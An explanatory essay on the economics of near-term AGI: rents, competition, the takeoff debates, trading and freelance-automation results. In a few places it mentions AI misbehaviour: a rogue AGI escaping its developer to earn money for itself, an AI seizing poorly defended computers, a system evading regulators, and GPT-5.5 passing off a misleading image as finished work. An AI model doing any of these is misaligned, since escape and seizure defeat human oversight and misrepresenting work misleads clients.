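# Would a Near-Term AGI Earn Large Economic Rents or Be Crowded Out by Competitors?

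## The question and the economics behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work that people do for pay. Near-term AGI is a more modest version that can do most commercial computer-based work at a professional level, without being far beyond all humans and all other AI systems. Opinions differ widely on what such a system would earn. It might earn far more than its costs because nothing else could do the same work so cheaply, or rival AI systems and human firms that use AI might undercut it until those profits were gone. The answer matters to investors in AI companies. It also matters to people who study the risks of AI, because a system that could make money quickly could use it to acquire other resources.

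The upper limit in the definition matters because a system that outclassed everyone at everything would face no real competition. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, sets a similar limit. Its "minimal AGI" equals or exceeds the average person both at tasks and at coordinating with others, but does not exceed the best person at every task. Such a system still faces competitors, so the economics of competition applies to it.

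### Three claimants

The question has three parts, one for each party that might receive the money.

The question is whether the developer, the company that trains and owns the model, can sell the model's work for much more than it costs to supply.

Firms that use the model also compete, and the question is whether AI-only firms or human-plus-AI firms win the business. In an AI-only firm, AI systems make all the decisions and do all the computer-based work, though people may still own the firm or do physical work for it. In a human-plus-AI firm, people direct, check or complement the AI.

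The last claimant is the AI system itself, keeping what it earns. It might have escaped its developer's control, or its owner might let it trade for itself. Could one such system grow rich?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. If human-plus-AI firms win every market but must all buy from the same developer, that developer does very well while AI-only firms fail. The reverse is also possible, as a model by Imas and colleagues shows. In it, any firm can run as many copies of the AI as it likes for the price of the computing power, and new firms enter until the active ones only break even. If the AI becomes good enough at coordinating with its own copies, one giant AI-only firm takes over the largest market but still earns nothing above its costs. The zero profit follows from the model's assumptions, so the paper is not evidence that rents would vanish in practice,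 but it does show that a firm can dominate a market without profiting much from it.

The AI system itself is a third case, because when a developer sells an AGI's work, the money goes to the developer and the system has no claim to it. To grow rich, the system would have to hold money, pay for its own computing and find work that brings in more than the computing costs. If its developer is also selling access to identical copies, the system has to compete with them. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, an essay about a hypothetical system named Alice, considers the value of the know-how that the system carries. Unless Alice is very powerful, that value depends on how readily investors can fund the enormous up-front cost of training. Where such funding is plentiful, others will own comparable models, so the know-how in a runaway copy is worth less.

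### Costs, rents and surpluses

Marginal cost is the increase in total cost from producing one more unit. For an AI developer, it is mostly the cost of the computing time that one more job uses. Fixed costs, such as the expense of training a model, do not vary with the number of units produced.

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines it as the difference between what someone gains from a chosen action and what the next best alternative would bring. In an example from Imas and colleagues, six programmers are the only people who can serve a large market. Each earns 1.49 units and could get 0.25 by staying out of production, so 1.24 of the pay is rent. This rent exists because nobody can add a seventh programmer. But anyone with access to an AI model can copy its skill for the cost of the computing, and scarcity rents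 of this kind then disappear.

For a business, rent means profit that competition has not removed. It is smaller than the profit in the company's accounts, because economists count the ordinary return on investors' money as a cost. CORE Econ calls that return normal profit. A firm that earns no rent can therefore stay in business, since its investors still earn about what they would have earned elsewhere.

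Most of the rent that people expect from AGI is innovation rent, the temporary profit above the normal return that an innovator makes by introducing something new. CORE Econ's *Innovation, information, and the networked economy* describes its usual course. The innovator first spends money on research and development before earning anything from the invention. If the invention works, profits rise above normal and attract imitators, who copy it, and the innovator eventually returns to earning the normal return. Meanwhile, firms that keep using the old method face falling prices and may go out of business. Patents slow this process in the drug industry, where the price of a protected medicine is sometimes ten times the cost of making it.

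Consumer surplus is the total difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Much of the benefit of an innovation ends up there. When fishermen in Kerala, India, got mobile phones, they could call the coastal markets from sea and land their catch where the price was highest. CORE Econ reports that fishermen and consumers gained and the dealers between them lost.

### One job at three costs

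Suppose a company wants a product manual translated and laid out. A person working alone does it for $100, a person with an older AI system does it for $30, and the AGI does it for $10. These figures include normal profit and all the costs of the job except the fixed cost of developing the AI. The results are equally good, and several firms already offer the $30 service.

Before the AGI arrives, competition among those firms keeps the price at $30, so the customer already gains $70 compared with unaided work. Then one seller offers the AGI. It would lose the customer to a firm with the older AI if it charged $31, and it would give up income needlessly if it charged $15. So it charges just under $30, and since the job costs it $10, its rent is about $20.

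The AGI can earn at most $20 in rent, not the full $90 difference between it and an unaided person. Customers no longer pay $100 because the older AI has already passed $70 of the saving on to them, and the AGI cannot get that back.

Then a rival also gets its cost down to $10. If the first seller asks $29, the second can take all the work by asking $28. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $10, below which either would make a loss. The rent is now zero and the customer has gained $90.

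| Who can do the job | Price | Rent per job to the cheapest seller | Customer's gain compared with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $100 | none | none |
| People with an older AI | $30 | none | $70 |
| The same, plus one AGI seller | just under $30 | about $20 | just over $70 |
| The same, plus two AGI sellers | $10 | none | $90 |

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883 how competition between just two sellers can remove the whole rent, but his argument depends on strict conditions. Buyers must see both prices and regard the two products as identical. Each seller must be able to serve the whole market alone, and the two must not collude. Any of these conditions can fail with AI. For example, if the rival has enough computing power for only a third of the jobs, the first seller can keep charging more than $10 for the rest.

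The example also treats the owner of the model and the seller of the finished job as one party. If they are separate, they must divide the $20. A developer that sells access to any firm can keep nearly all of it, since the firms using the model will bid against each other for the work. A firm that has something the others lack, such as a licence or the customer's trust, can demand a share. Similarly, CORE Econ reports that much of the benefit of mobile phones in Niger went to the traders who, unlike the farmers, had the means to take crops to other markets.

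### The next-best supplier

The next-best supplier is the cheapest rival able to do the same job, and its cost limits what the leader can charge. Over the whole period of a lead, the rent comes to roughly

rent ≈ (next-best supplier's cost − leader's cost) × jobs per month × months the gap lasts

With a gap of $20 per job, a million jobs a month and a six-month lead, the developer would earn $120 million in rents. If the AGI cost $1 billion to train, recovering that would take 50 months at the same rate. An AGI can therefore earn large rents per job and still be a poor investment. Once a rival has pushed the price down to marginal cost, further sales contribute nothing toward the cost of training.

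The gap can also reflect quality. If the customer would pay $15 extra for the AGI's better translation, the seller can charge up to $45 and the rent rises to $35. But the gap can shrink once the AGI is on sale, because part of the $30 is workers' pay, and people who are losing work may accept less. When Imas and colleagues introduce minimal AGI into an economy of fourteen workers, all fourteen keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls by about 30 percent, from 4.15 to 2.90. Suppose that $25 of the $30 is pay and that it falls by the same proportion. The human-plus-AI firm can then do the job for $22.50, and the AGI's rent, excluding any premium for quality, shrinks to about $12.50 even without a second AGI. Imas and colleagues call their results scenarios rather than forecasts, so the size of the fall means little outside their example, though its direction is more credible.

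Sales volume depends on the price. A customer who values the manual at only $20 will not buy it at $30, even though the AGI could do the job for $10. If there are many such customers, the seller may earn more in total by charging less. A rent of $20 is therefore the most it can get per job, and it may choose to take less. If it keeps the price at $30, those jobs go undone and nobody gets the benefit. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares a monopoly in AI with a competitive market at the same level of AI productivity, and finds that moving toward competition raises output and leaves more for a government to redistribute. The paper leaves open whether a monopoly might make up for this by speeding up AI development, which matters because investors fund training partly in the hope of earning rents.

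Opinions differ most on the factor of time. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that a company might earn back a valuation of $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's when the essay appeared, through a three-to-six-month monopoly on AGI. By the formula above, earning that much in six months at $20 a job would require about four billion jobs a month. A company could do this only if its AGI did far more valuable work than translating manuals or immediately found a very large market.

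### What each side has to show

For an AGI developer to earn large rents, its system must be much better than its rivals' at work that many customers want, and it must stay that way. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* compares AGI with coal and oil, arguing that only immensely wealthy actors can develop it and that the few laboratories and states that control it will live off the rents. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, which is imperfect. A cheap oil field keeps earning rent because nobody can copy it and the world also needs oil from more expensive fields, whereas a developer's advantage lasts only until a rival trains a comparable model. Anyone who expects large rents therefore has to explain what would keep rivals out, such as the cost of training, a shortage of computing power, or a way for the leader to pull further ahead.

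Those who expect crowding out have to show that a close rival will exist when the AGI arrives or soon after, and that customers will switch to it. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, would bring each laboratory's software toward the same level of performance. The laboratories already buy similar hardware from the same few suppliers and train on much the same data, so they would end up selling the same thing, and the price would fall to cost. AGI could be worth trillions to its users and still earn its developers little, much as water companies supply something vital without large profits.

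The essay concedes that this convergence may be slow and very expensive, and an innovation rent is what a leader earns while others catch up. It also grants that laboratories could keep profiting from data that only they hold, and that a short lead might turn into lasting dominance. Measured lead times between developers therefore matter more in this dispute than long-run theory.

Neither case settles what happens to the other two claimants, AI-only firms and AI systems acting for themselves. Someone who expects AI-only firms to win has to show that removing people lowers costs by more than it harms the work. The comparison has to be with people using equally good AI, since unaided people are no longer the next-best supplier. Trials in which AI systems run real shops are early evidence on that point. It is harder still to show that an AI system would earn rents for itself. The system would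 need an advantage over everyone else who can rent a similar model, including its own developer's customers, and it would have to be able to keep what it earns.

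## The argument that earlier systems will already have taken the easy profits

In the translation example, the AGI could earn only about $20 a job because firms with an older AI were already selling the same work for $30. Some people expect such firms to exist in nearly every line of work by the time an AGI arrives, while others think an AGI could arrive before anyone has built them. The dispute began in 2008 as an argument about whether one small project could overtake the whole world economy. The economic question is how much profit would be available to a capable newcomer.

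### The UberTool thought experiment

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked his blog's readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company says it has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions improving them in private over many rounds, perhaps selling a few minor patents but keeping the main advances for itself. By the time it enters the market, it expects its costs to be so low that it can dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of that would justify an investment, so Hanson asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had such a chance.

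*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and the exchange that followed. Hanson's closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated a computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argues that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a wide community of builders and users. A firm that works in private cuts itself off from that community.

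Ordinary commerce also spreads the gains. When firms specialise and buy inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers share in its gains. Ideas leak, so rivals copy the best product, and shared standards make copying easier. Firms that serve different niches can all survive. Hanson points out that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He attributes the difference mainly to such leaks.

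Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted these factors but put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Building a better mouse did not improve the brains of Engelbart's team, but an AI that improved its own design could use the improvement at once to look for the next one. The gains could then stay inside one system instead of spreading through trade and imitation. Control of computing power might help keep them there. Many firms can share a good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could shut other AIs out of them. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build on their earlier wins any more than human tool-makers do.

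Unlike UberTool, AI developers sell each generation of models while they train the next, so other firms can use the earlier models long before an AGI exists.

### Half the money, six months earlier

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned this point about earlier products into an argument about investment. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano imagines a developer that spends $X on an AGI powerful enough to seize control of the world. Six months earlier, he argues, spending half as much on a weaker system that could only transform the world would almost certainly have paid off, because its owner would have enjoyed "6 months of absurd profits". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate the essay at length online.

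Suppose a system that is ready in July costs X = $20 billion. In January, $10 billion would have bought a weaker system that could still do a lot of paid work. Nothing else could have matched that system until July, so it would have earned more than it cost, and investors who foresaw this would have funded it. The July system would therefore have to compete with the January system, which would already have customers. The January system would likewise have competed with a $5 billion system from the previous July, and so on back to today's weak systems. Each new system would earn only what its improvement over the previous one is worth.

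If one investor can foresee the "absurd profits," others can too, and several similar systems would then push the price down toward cost. Investors would keep funding such systems only until the expected return was about normal. The earlier system would not get six months of exceptional profits, but the newcomer would be in a worse position, because it would face several competitors in July instead of one. It would find little profit that existing firms and AI systems had been unable to take. Developers as a group might still have earned a great deal by then.

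Christiano's conclusion depends on three premises, all of which Yudkowsky disputes: that half the money buys a large share of the earning power, that investors see the opportunity and can act on it, and that there is no threshold below which a system is nearly worthless.

### Does a slightly weaker system earn slightly less?

Yudkowsky thinks that similar technology often fails to produce similar ability, and that similar ability often fails to produce similar income. He asks where to find an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He knows of no cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. He also cites AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods, but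 the first AlphaFold was not.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, illustrates how nearly all the value could arrive at once even if progress were perfectly steady. In its example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society.

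Christiano is surprised when $X of research yields something worth far more than $X, but he is not surprised by a tenfold return in a case picked because it worked well. Yudkowsky's cases were all picked this way. They show that a near miss can be worth very little, but not how often that happens when many companies are trying to make a product useful.

Yudkowsky also argues that regulation and bureaucracy keep modest improvements from earning anything. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if permission to sell the vaccine takes years. An AI that can drive a car earns nothing until a government allows the car on the road. Christiano responds by listing things that better AI could help produce, including solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and thinks it unlikely that every country would refuse them.

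This objection is weaker than it looks for a near-term AGI. A rule that keeps earlier AIs out of medicine would also keep out the AGI, unless the AGI could persuade the regulator or evade the rule. Yudkowsky has in mind a system powerful enough to get around governments altogether. A system only somewhat better than its rivals would be no more able than those rivals to collect the profits, even though they would still be available.

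### Would investors have noticed?

A weaker system could take the easy profits only if somebody realised it would be profitable. Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, which is something people could find out but few yet know. He thinks Christiano imagines a world with no such secrets about AI. In that world, every profitable approach would already have attracted money, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks real institutions are far less alert to such opportunities. If they acted on every one, he says, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared.

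He adds that inventions often come from small parts of a large field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on vehicles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, came from a team of about 15 people using a large company's computers. Other companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no comparable team was trying to build a similar system.

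Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump in performance to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Such a jump is harder once large laboratories are already in the field. He says it is hard to pull ahead when companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, though it could still happen. He would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

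Spending has since reached the hundreds of billions, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Much of that pays for data centres rather than research, but investors are clearly not overlooking AI models of the kind already on sale. They could still be overlooking something else. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the decisive prototype appears elsewhere.

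### What successful start-ups show

Start-ups look like a counterexample to Christiano's argument. New companies sometimes grow very rich in industries full of established firms, and venture capital exists to fund them. If large profits can go unclaimed in crowded industries, they might also go unclaimed in AI.

Start-ups would be evidence of neglected profit only if all of them together, including those that failed, earned far more than other investments of similar risk. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Ninety fail, nine return $3 million each and one returns $85 million. Viewed alone, the winner looks like a fortune that the rest of the industry missed, but the fund as a whole gets back $112 million. That 12 percent gain may be no more than fair compensation for the risk and the wait.

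This argument counters the claim that investors routinely overlook easy profits. It does not rule out a large rent for one company, because the winner in the example still made 85 times its investment. Average returns can be ordinary even if one developer, which nobody could have picked beforehand, earns far more than the rest.

Christiano's view also can't be tested if "crowded" is defined after the fact, because a defender could say of any successful firm that it was the only one working on its particular problem, so its field was not crowded. A test has to name the field in advance and define it by what customers pay for, such as writing software or translating documents, rather than by the method that turned out to work.

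### Sharp thresholds

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could work like a nuclear chain reaction, so that a system just below a threshold would have little effect and one just above it would have an enormous effect. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky sees a similar jump in evolution, because chimpanzee brains closely resemble human brains but chimpanzees made no partial progress toward reaching the Moon.

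Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. At some point AI will double the overall speed of AI research, and he suggests that the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly improve it. AI developers, however, constantly select for usefulness and should find such changes early. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that has brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Setting one up would sharply increase its sales, but few companies that care about profit would have forgotten to do so.

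Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can prove his case about self-improvement, but a threshold there need not produce a sudden jump in earnings. A system that falls just short of improving itself without help could still translate, write software and answer customers. Yudkowsky accepts that someone may well make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end. He replies to Christiano that this would not matter, because he expects the next system to kill everyone. The two therefore disagree less about who gets the easy commercial profits than the tone of their exchange suggests.

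### What each side expected to see

Christiano's formal prediction is that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Alexander, he still gives a sudden takeoff about one chance in three. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short forum essay, argues that AI could develop gradually and still fail this test, because it would be a small part of the economy until late in its development.

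*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a reply to the essay, works out the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and world output is the sum of human and AI output. The outcome then depends on whether AI output grows each year by a factor above or below about three. The table below fixes human output at 100 and adds a case in which AI output quadruples.

| Year | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, quadrupling | World output |
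|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 3 | 103 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 13 | 113 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

If AI output triples each year, world output nearly doubles over the first four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. World output then doubles again in year five, so Christiano's test is just met. If AI output quadruples each year, world output rises by only half before the one-year doubling, so the test is not met, yet AI already produces a third of world output in year four. Earlier systems could therefore have taken much of the business even if the claim about doubling times is false.

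Revenue is a more direct measure. In 2021 Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting what technology companies already spent on research, and that it would probably be in the trillions before AI's effects became overwhelming. Yudkowsky called trillions in revenue before that point "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected bureaucracy to hold AI back and world output to stay on trend until a sudden end. But he allowed for jumps in income where regulation is light, such as in programming tools and companion chatbots.

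So far the revenue figures fit both men's expectations. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) give annual rates that add up to about $135 billion, though both relied on unnamed sources. That total is well on the way to a few hundred billion dollars but far short of trillions.

Revenue has grown faster than Christiano guessed for at least one product. He suggested that Codex, a programming model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, might start with revenue below $10 million a year and double it annually. At that rate, Codex would earn at most $320 million in 2026, about half of one percent of the revenue that Reuters reports for just one company that sells heavily to programmers, Anthropic.

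Gradualists have tried to calculate how much such evidence should count. Suppose a sudden takeoff could begin when AI revenue is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $135 billion is a little past the fourth of the six steps, so someone who expected a sudden takeoff would have given revenue about a 30 percent chance of getting this far first. A gradualist would have thought it nearly certain, so the odds should move toward the gradualist view by a factor of about three.

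Believers in sudden takeoff object that they never made this prediction. One can expect today's kind of AI to level off at the scale of the internet and still expect a different kind of system to appear suddenly. The objection is fair, and it makes the factor of three unreliable. Still, companies were already selling this much AI work before there was any agreement that AGI had arrived.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a reason not to assume that visible profits soon disappear. Christiano estimated in 2021 that Nvidia sold its chips at ten times their cost, and he expected competitors to erode the markup. Five years later, its sales were still growing very fast, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Revenue does not measure the markup, but some of the richest companies in the world could see what Nvidia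 was earning and have not been able to take its business away.

Revenue can also understate how much of the easy work earlier systems have taken. Yudkowsky noted that competing sellers may earn much less than the value they create. AI translation sold at close to cost, for example, would bring in little revenue and still leave a new AGI almost nothing to earn from translating. Christiano's argument therefore applies to each job that earlier systems could already do at an acceptable standard. It is not a reason to expect low profits on other work, where the new AGI would still be competing with people using weaker tools.

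## Where unclaimed profit could be found

A new AGI could look for profit in mispriced securities, in work that people still do, or in products that nobody has invented yet. These opportunities differ widely in size and in how many capable competitors already pursue them.

### Mispriced securities

Trading looks like the quickest way for an AI system to make money, because it needs no customers or staff. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can buy it and wait. But buying pushes the price up, so the profit on each share shrinks as more money goes in.

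Suppose a share costs $100, an AGI correctly works out that it is worth $110, and every million shares it buys raise the price by $1. The first shares earn it nearly $10 each, but after it has bought ten million, the price is $110 and there is no profit left. It has paid an average of $105 a share, or $1.05 billion in total, and made $50 million. More capital would not help, because any further shares would cost more than they are worth. If a second trader spots the same mispricing, the two have to share the $50 million. The first five million shares earn $37.5 million of that, so the trader who buys first gets most of the profit.

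Nobody knows how much mispricing exists, since much of it may have gone unnoticed, but economists have measured the profit that comes from speed alone. When the price of a stock index changes in Chicago, related securities elsewhere keep their old prices for an instant, and traders race to buy or sell before those prices change. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied these races using 43 days of messages from 2015 between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The messages include orders that arrived too late, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. The economists valued each race by comparing the price the winner got with the market price shortly afterwards.

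Traders raced each other 537 times a day over the shares of a typical large British company. The winner usually beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second and made about £2. Scaled up to all the world's stock markets, the races were worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. This estimate extrapolates a long way from nine weeks on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also doesn't subtract what traders spend on the microwave links and specialised hardware needed to compete.

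Six firms already win 82 percent of the races. Greater intelligence would add little here, because a trader who wins by a second earns the same £2 as one who wins by a millionth of a second. An AGI might design faster equipment, but even if it won every race, it would earn less than 4 percent of the $135 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly take in together.

An AGI would have more to gain from trades that depend on judgement. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time" and that he could make billions that way. A system that read company reports better than Renaissance's software might be right more often. But trading firms can rent AI models too, and a small advantage is hard to tell from luck. At Mercer's success rate, a trader making even bets would need about 18,000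 independent trades before the results were clearly better than chance.

### Trading contests between language models

The best-known test of language models as traders is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 first ran in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency futures, partly with borrowed money, for about two and a half weeks.

| Model | Developer | Return |
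|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | −31% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −57% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −63% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000, a loss of 28 percent. Luck could easily explain Qwen's win. The models' returns typically lay about 35 percentage points from their average (the standard deviation). If six equally skilled traders had the same average and spread, the luckiest would typically finish about 16 percent up. Qwen also made only about 40 trades, and cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so those trades amount to fewer than 40 independent tests of its judgement.

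In a second season, the models traded American shares under four sets of rules. An experimental version of Grok came first, with an average gain of about 12 percent. Four accounts provide more evidence than one, but all of them traded in the same market over the same two weeks, so one lucky view of it could have raised all four results. Developers have since released much stronger models. The contests are therefore weak evidence of how a near-term AGI would trade, but they show that a model can be good at many kinds of work and still lose money quickly.

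### Work that people still do

The world's output is worth more than $100 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers as pay. If just a fifth of that pay were for work done at a computer, it would be about $10 trillion, or 2,000 times the profit available from being fastest in stock trading. An AGI could not keep all of this as profit, because the next-best supplier limits what it can charge, but even a 1% margin on $10 trillion would be $100 billion a year.

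Today's AI systems can do only some of this work unaided. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real freelance projects. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excluded physical work, projects that required talking to a client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They then bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects after checking them.

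Each project came with a brief, any necessary files, and a professional's finished work. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200 per project, but a few large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. All 240 projects together were worth about $144,000.

Human evaluators compared each AI system's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In the newest results, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 passes on 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent.

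Better models account for only part of the increase. The newer systems could use more than 30 professional applications, work for up to 24 hours and have a second AI agent criticise their drafts. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $30 in the original tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

If every project used Fable 5's full $150 limit, the cost per project that a client would accept would be about $950, more than the average price of $633. Actual costs were lower because most projects finished within the limit. A seller that knew beforehand which jobs the model could do would avoid most of the cost of failed projects and might make a good profit.

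Choosing the right jobs is hard, however, and so is checking the results. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who discovered this would probably not pay, so a business selling such work would still need a person to inspect the files.

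Fable 5 also competes with Opus 4.8, which can do about half as many projects. There could be as few as 18 projects, out of 240, that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. People remain the main competitors on the 84 percent that Fable 5 cannot do, and they can use the same AI models for parts of the job.

The pattern of AI systems' successes makes it difficult to predict where profits will appear. The Center for AI Safety finds that these systems do about as well on projects that take people a long time as on short ones. They need only minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music. An AI system could therefore earn a large margin on one job and fail at another that the same client considers easier.

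More recent models have also fallen short on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects from their workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be worth nothing to a client until somebody finishes it.

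A near-term AGI would by definition do most of these jobs well, and it would be the only seller able to do many of them without human help. That position could be worth a great deal while it lasted, but earlier AI is already changing the market. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If clients increasingly choose on price, a newcomer may find it harder to charge more for better work.

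### New products and discoveries

An AGI could make money without taking business from an existing supplier by inventing something, such as a drug for a disease that has no treatment or a battery that nobody else knows how to make. The potential value is larger than in trading or freelance work, but inventors usually keep very little of it.

Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. He used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept the whole benefit of rising productivity, profits would have grown with it, but the data were much closer to what would be expected if they had kept none and prices had fallen in step with costs. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first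 kept about 7 percent of the benefit, and he judged that competition then reduced this share by about 20 percent a year.

The two numbers give his result if one values future benefits at 9 percent less for each year of delay. An invention that saves the world $1 a year for ever is then worth about $11.11 today. The innovator gets 7 cents in the first year and less in each later year, which is worth about 24 cents today, or 2.2 percent of the total. In general,

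share kept ≈ initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate at which the share erodes)

The table shows how the result changes if an AGI initially captures more of the benefit or if rivals copy it faster. Only the first row uses Nordhaus's numbers.

| Case | Initial share | Time for the share to halve | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's estimate | 7% | over 3 years | 2.2% |
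| Rivals copy twice as fast | 7% | under 2 years | 1.3% |
| The innovator starts with half the benefit | 50% | over 3 years | 16% |
| It starts with half, but rivals soon copy it | 50% | 4 months | 2.2% |

An AGI's owner might keep more of the value it creates than the average innovator does. It could keep its inventions private, as UberTool planned to do, or release many products at once, before rivals could respond to any of them. Patents would also help in some industries, such as drugs.

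However, other AI systems could make copying much faster. A rival whose model is slightly too weak to invent a product might still be able to work out how it was made. Rivals with similar models might also make the same discovery at about the same time. Many inventions need clinical trials or new factories before they earn anything, and by then a competitor may have its own AGI. An AI system acting for itself would also have difficulty patenting its inventions, since American courts have ruled that the inventor on a patent must be human.

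Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure is an average over a whole economy, and it is uncertain because company accounts do not list profits from innovation separately. It is a good reason to expect most of the benefit of an AGI to go to people other than its developer, but the developer could still earn a lot. If the AGI's inventions were worth $10 trillion to the world, 2.2 percent would be $220 billion, enough to repay a very expensive training run.

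### Would AGIs create new demand?

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that AGIs would enlarge the available profit, which this comparison has so far mostly treated as a fixed amount for AGIs and their competitors to divide. Economists call the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour" fallacy. When a population grows, the newcomers take jobs, but they also start companies and find new things to do, so wages need not fall in the long run. Byrnes expects the same of AGIs that can found companies and do research.

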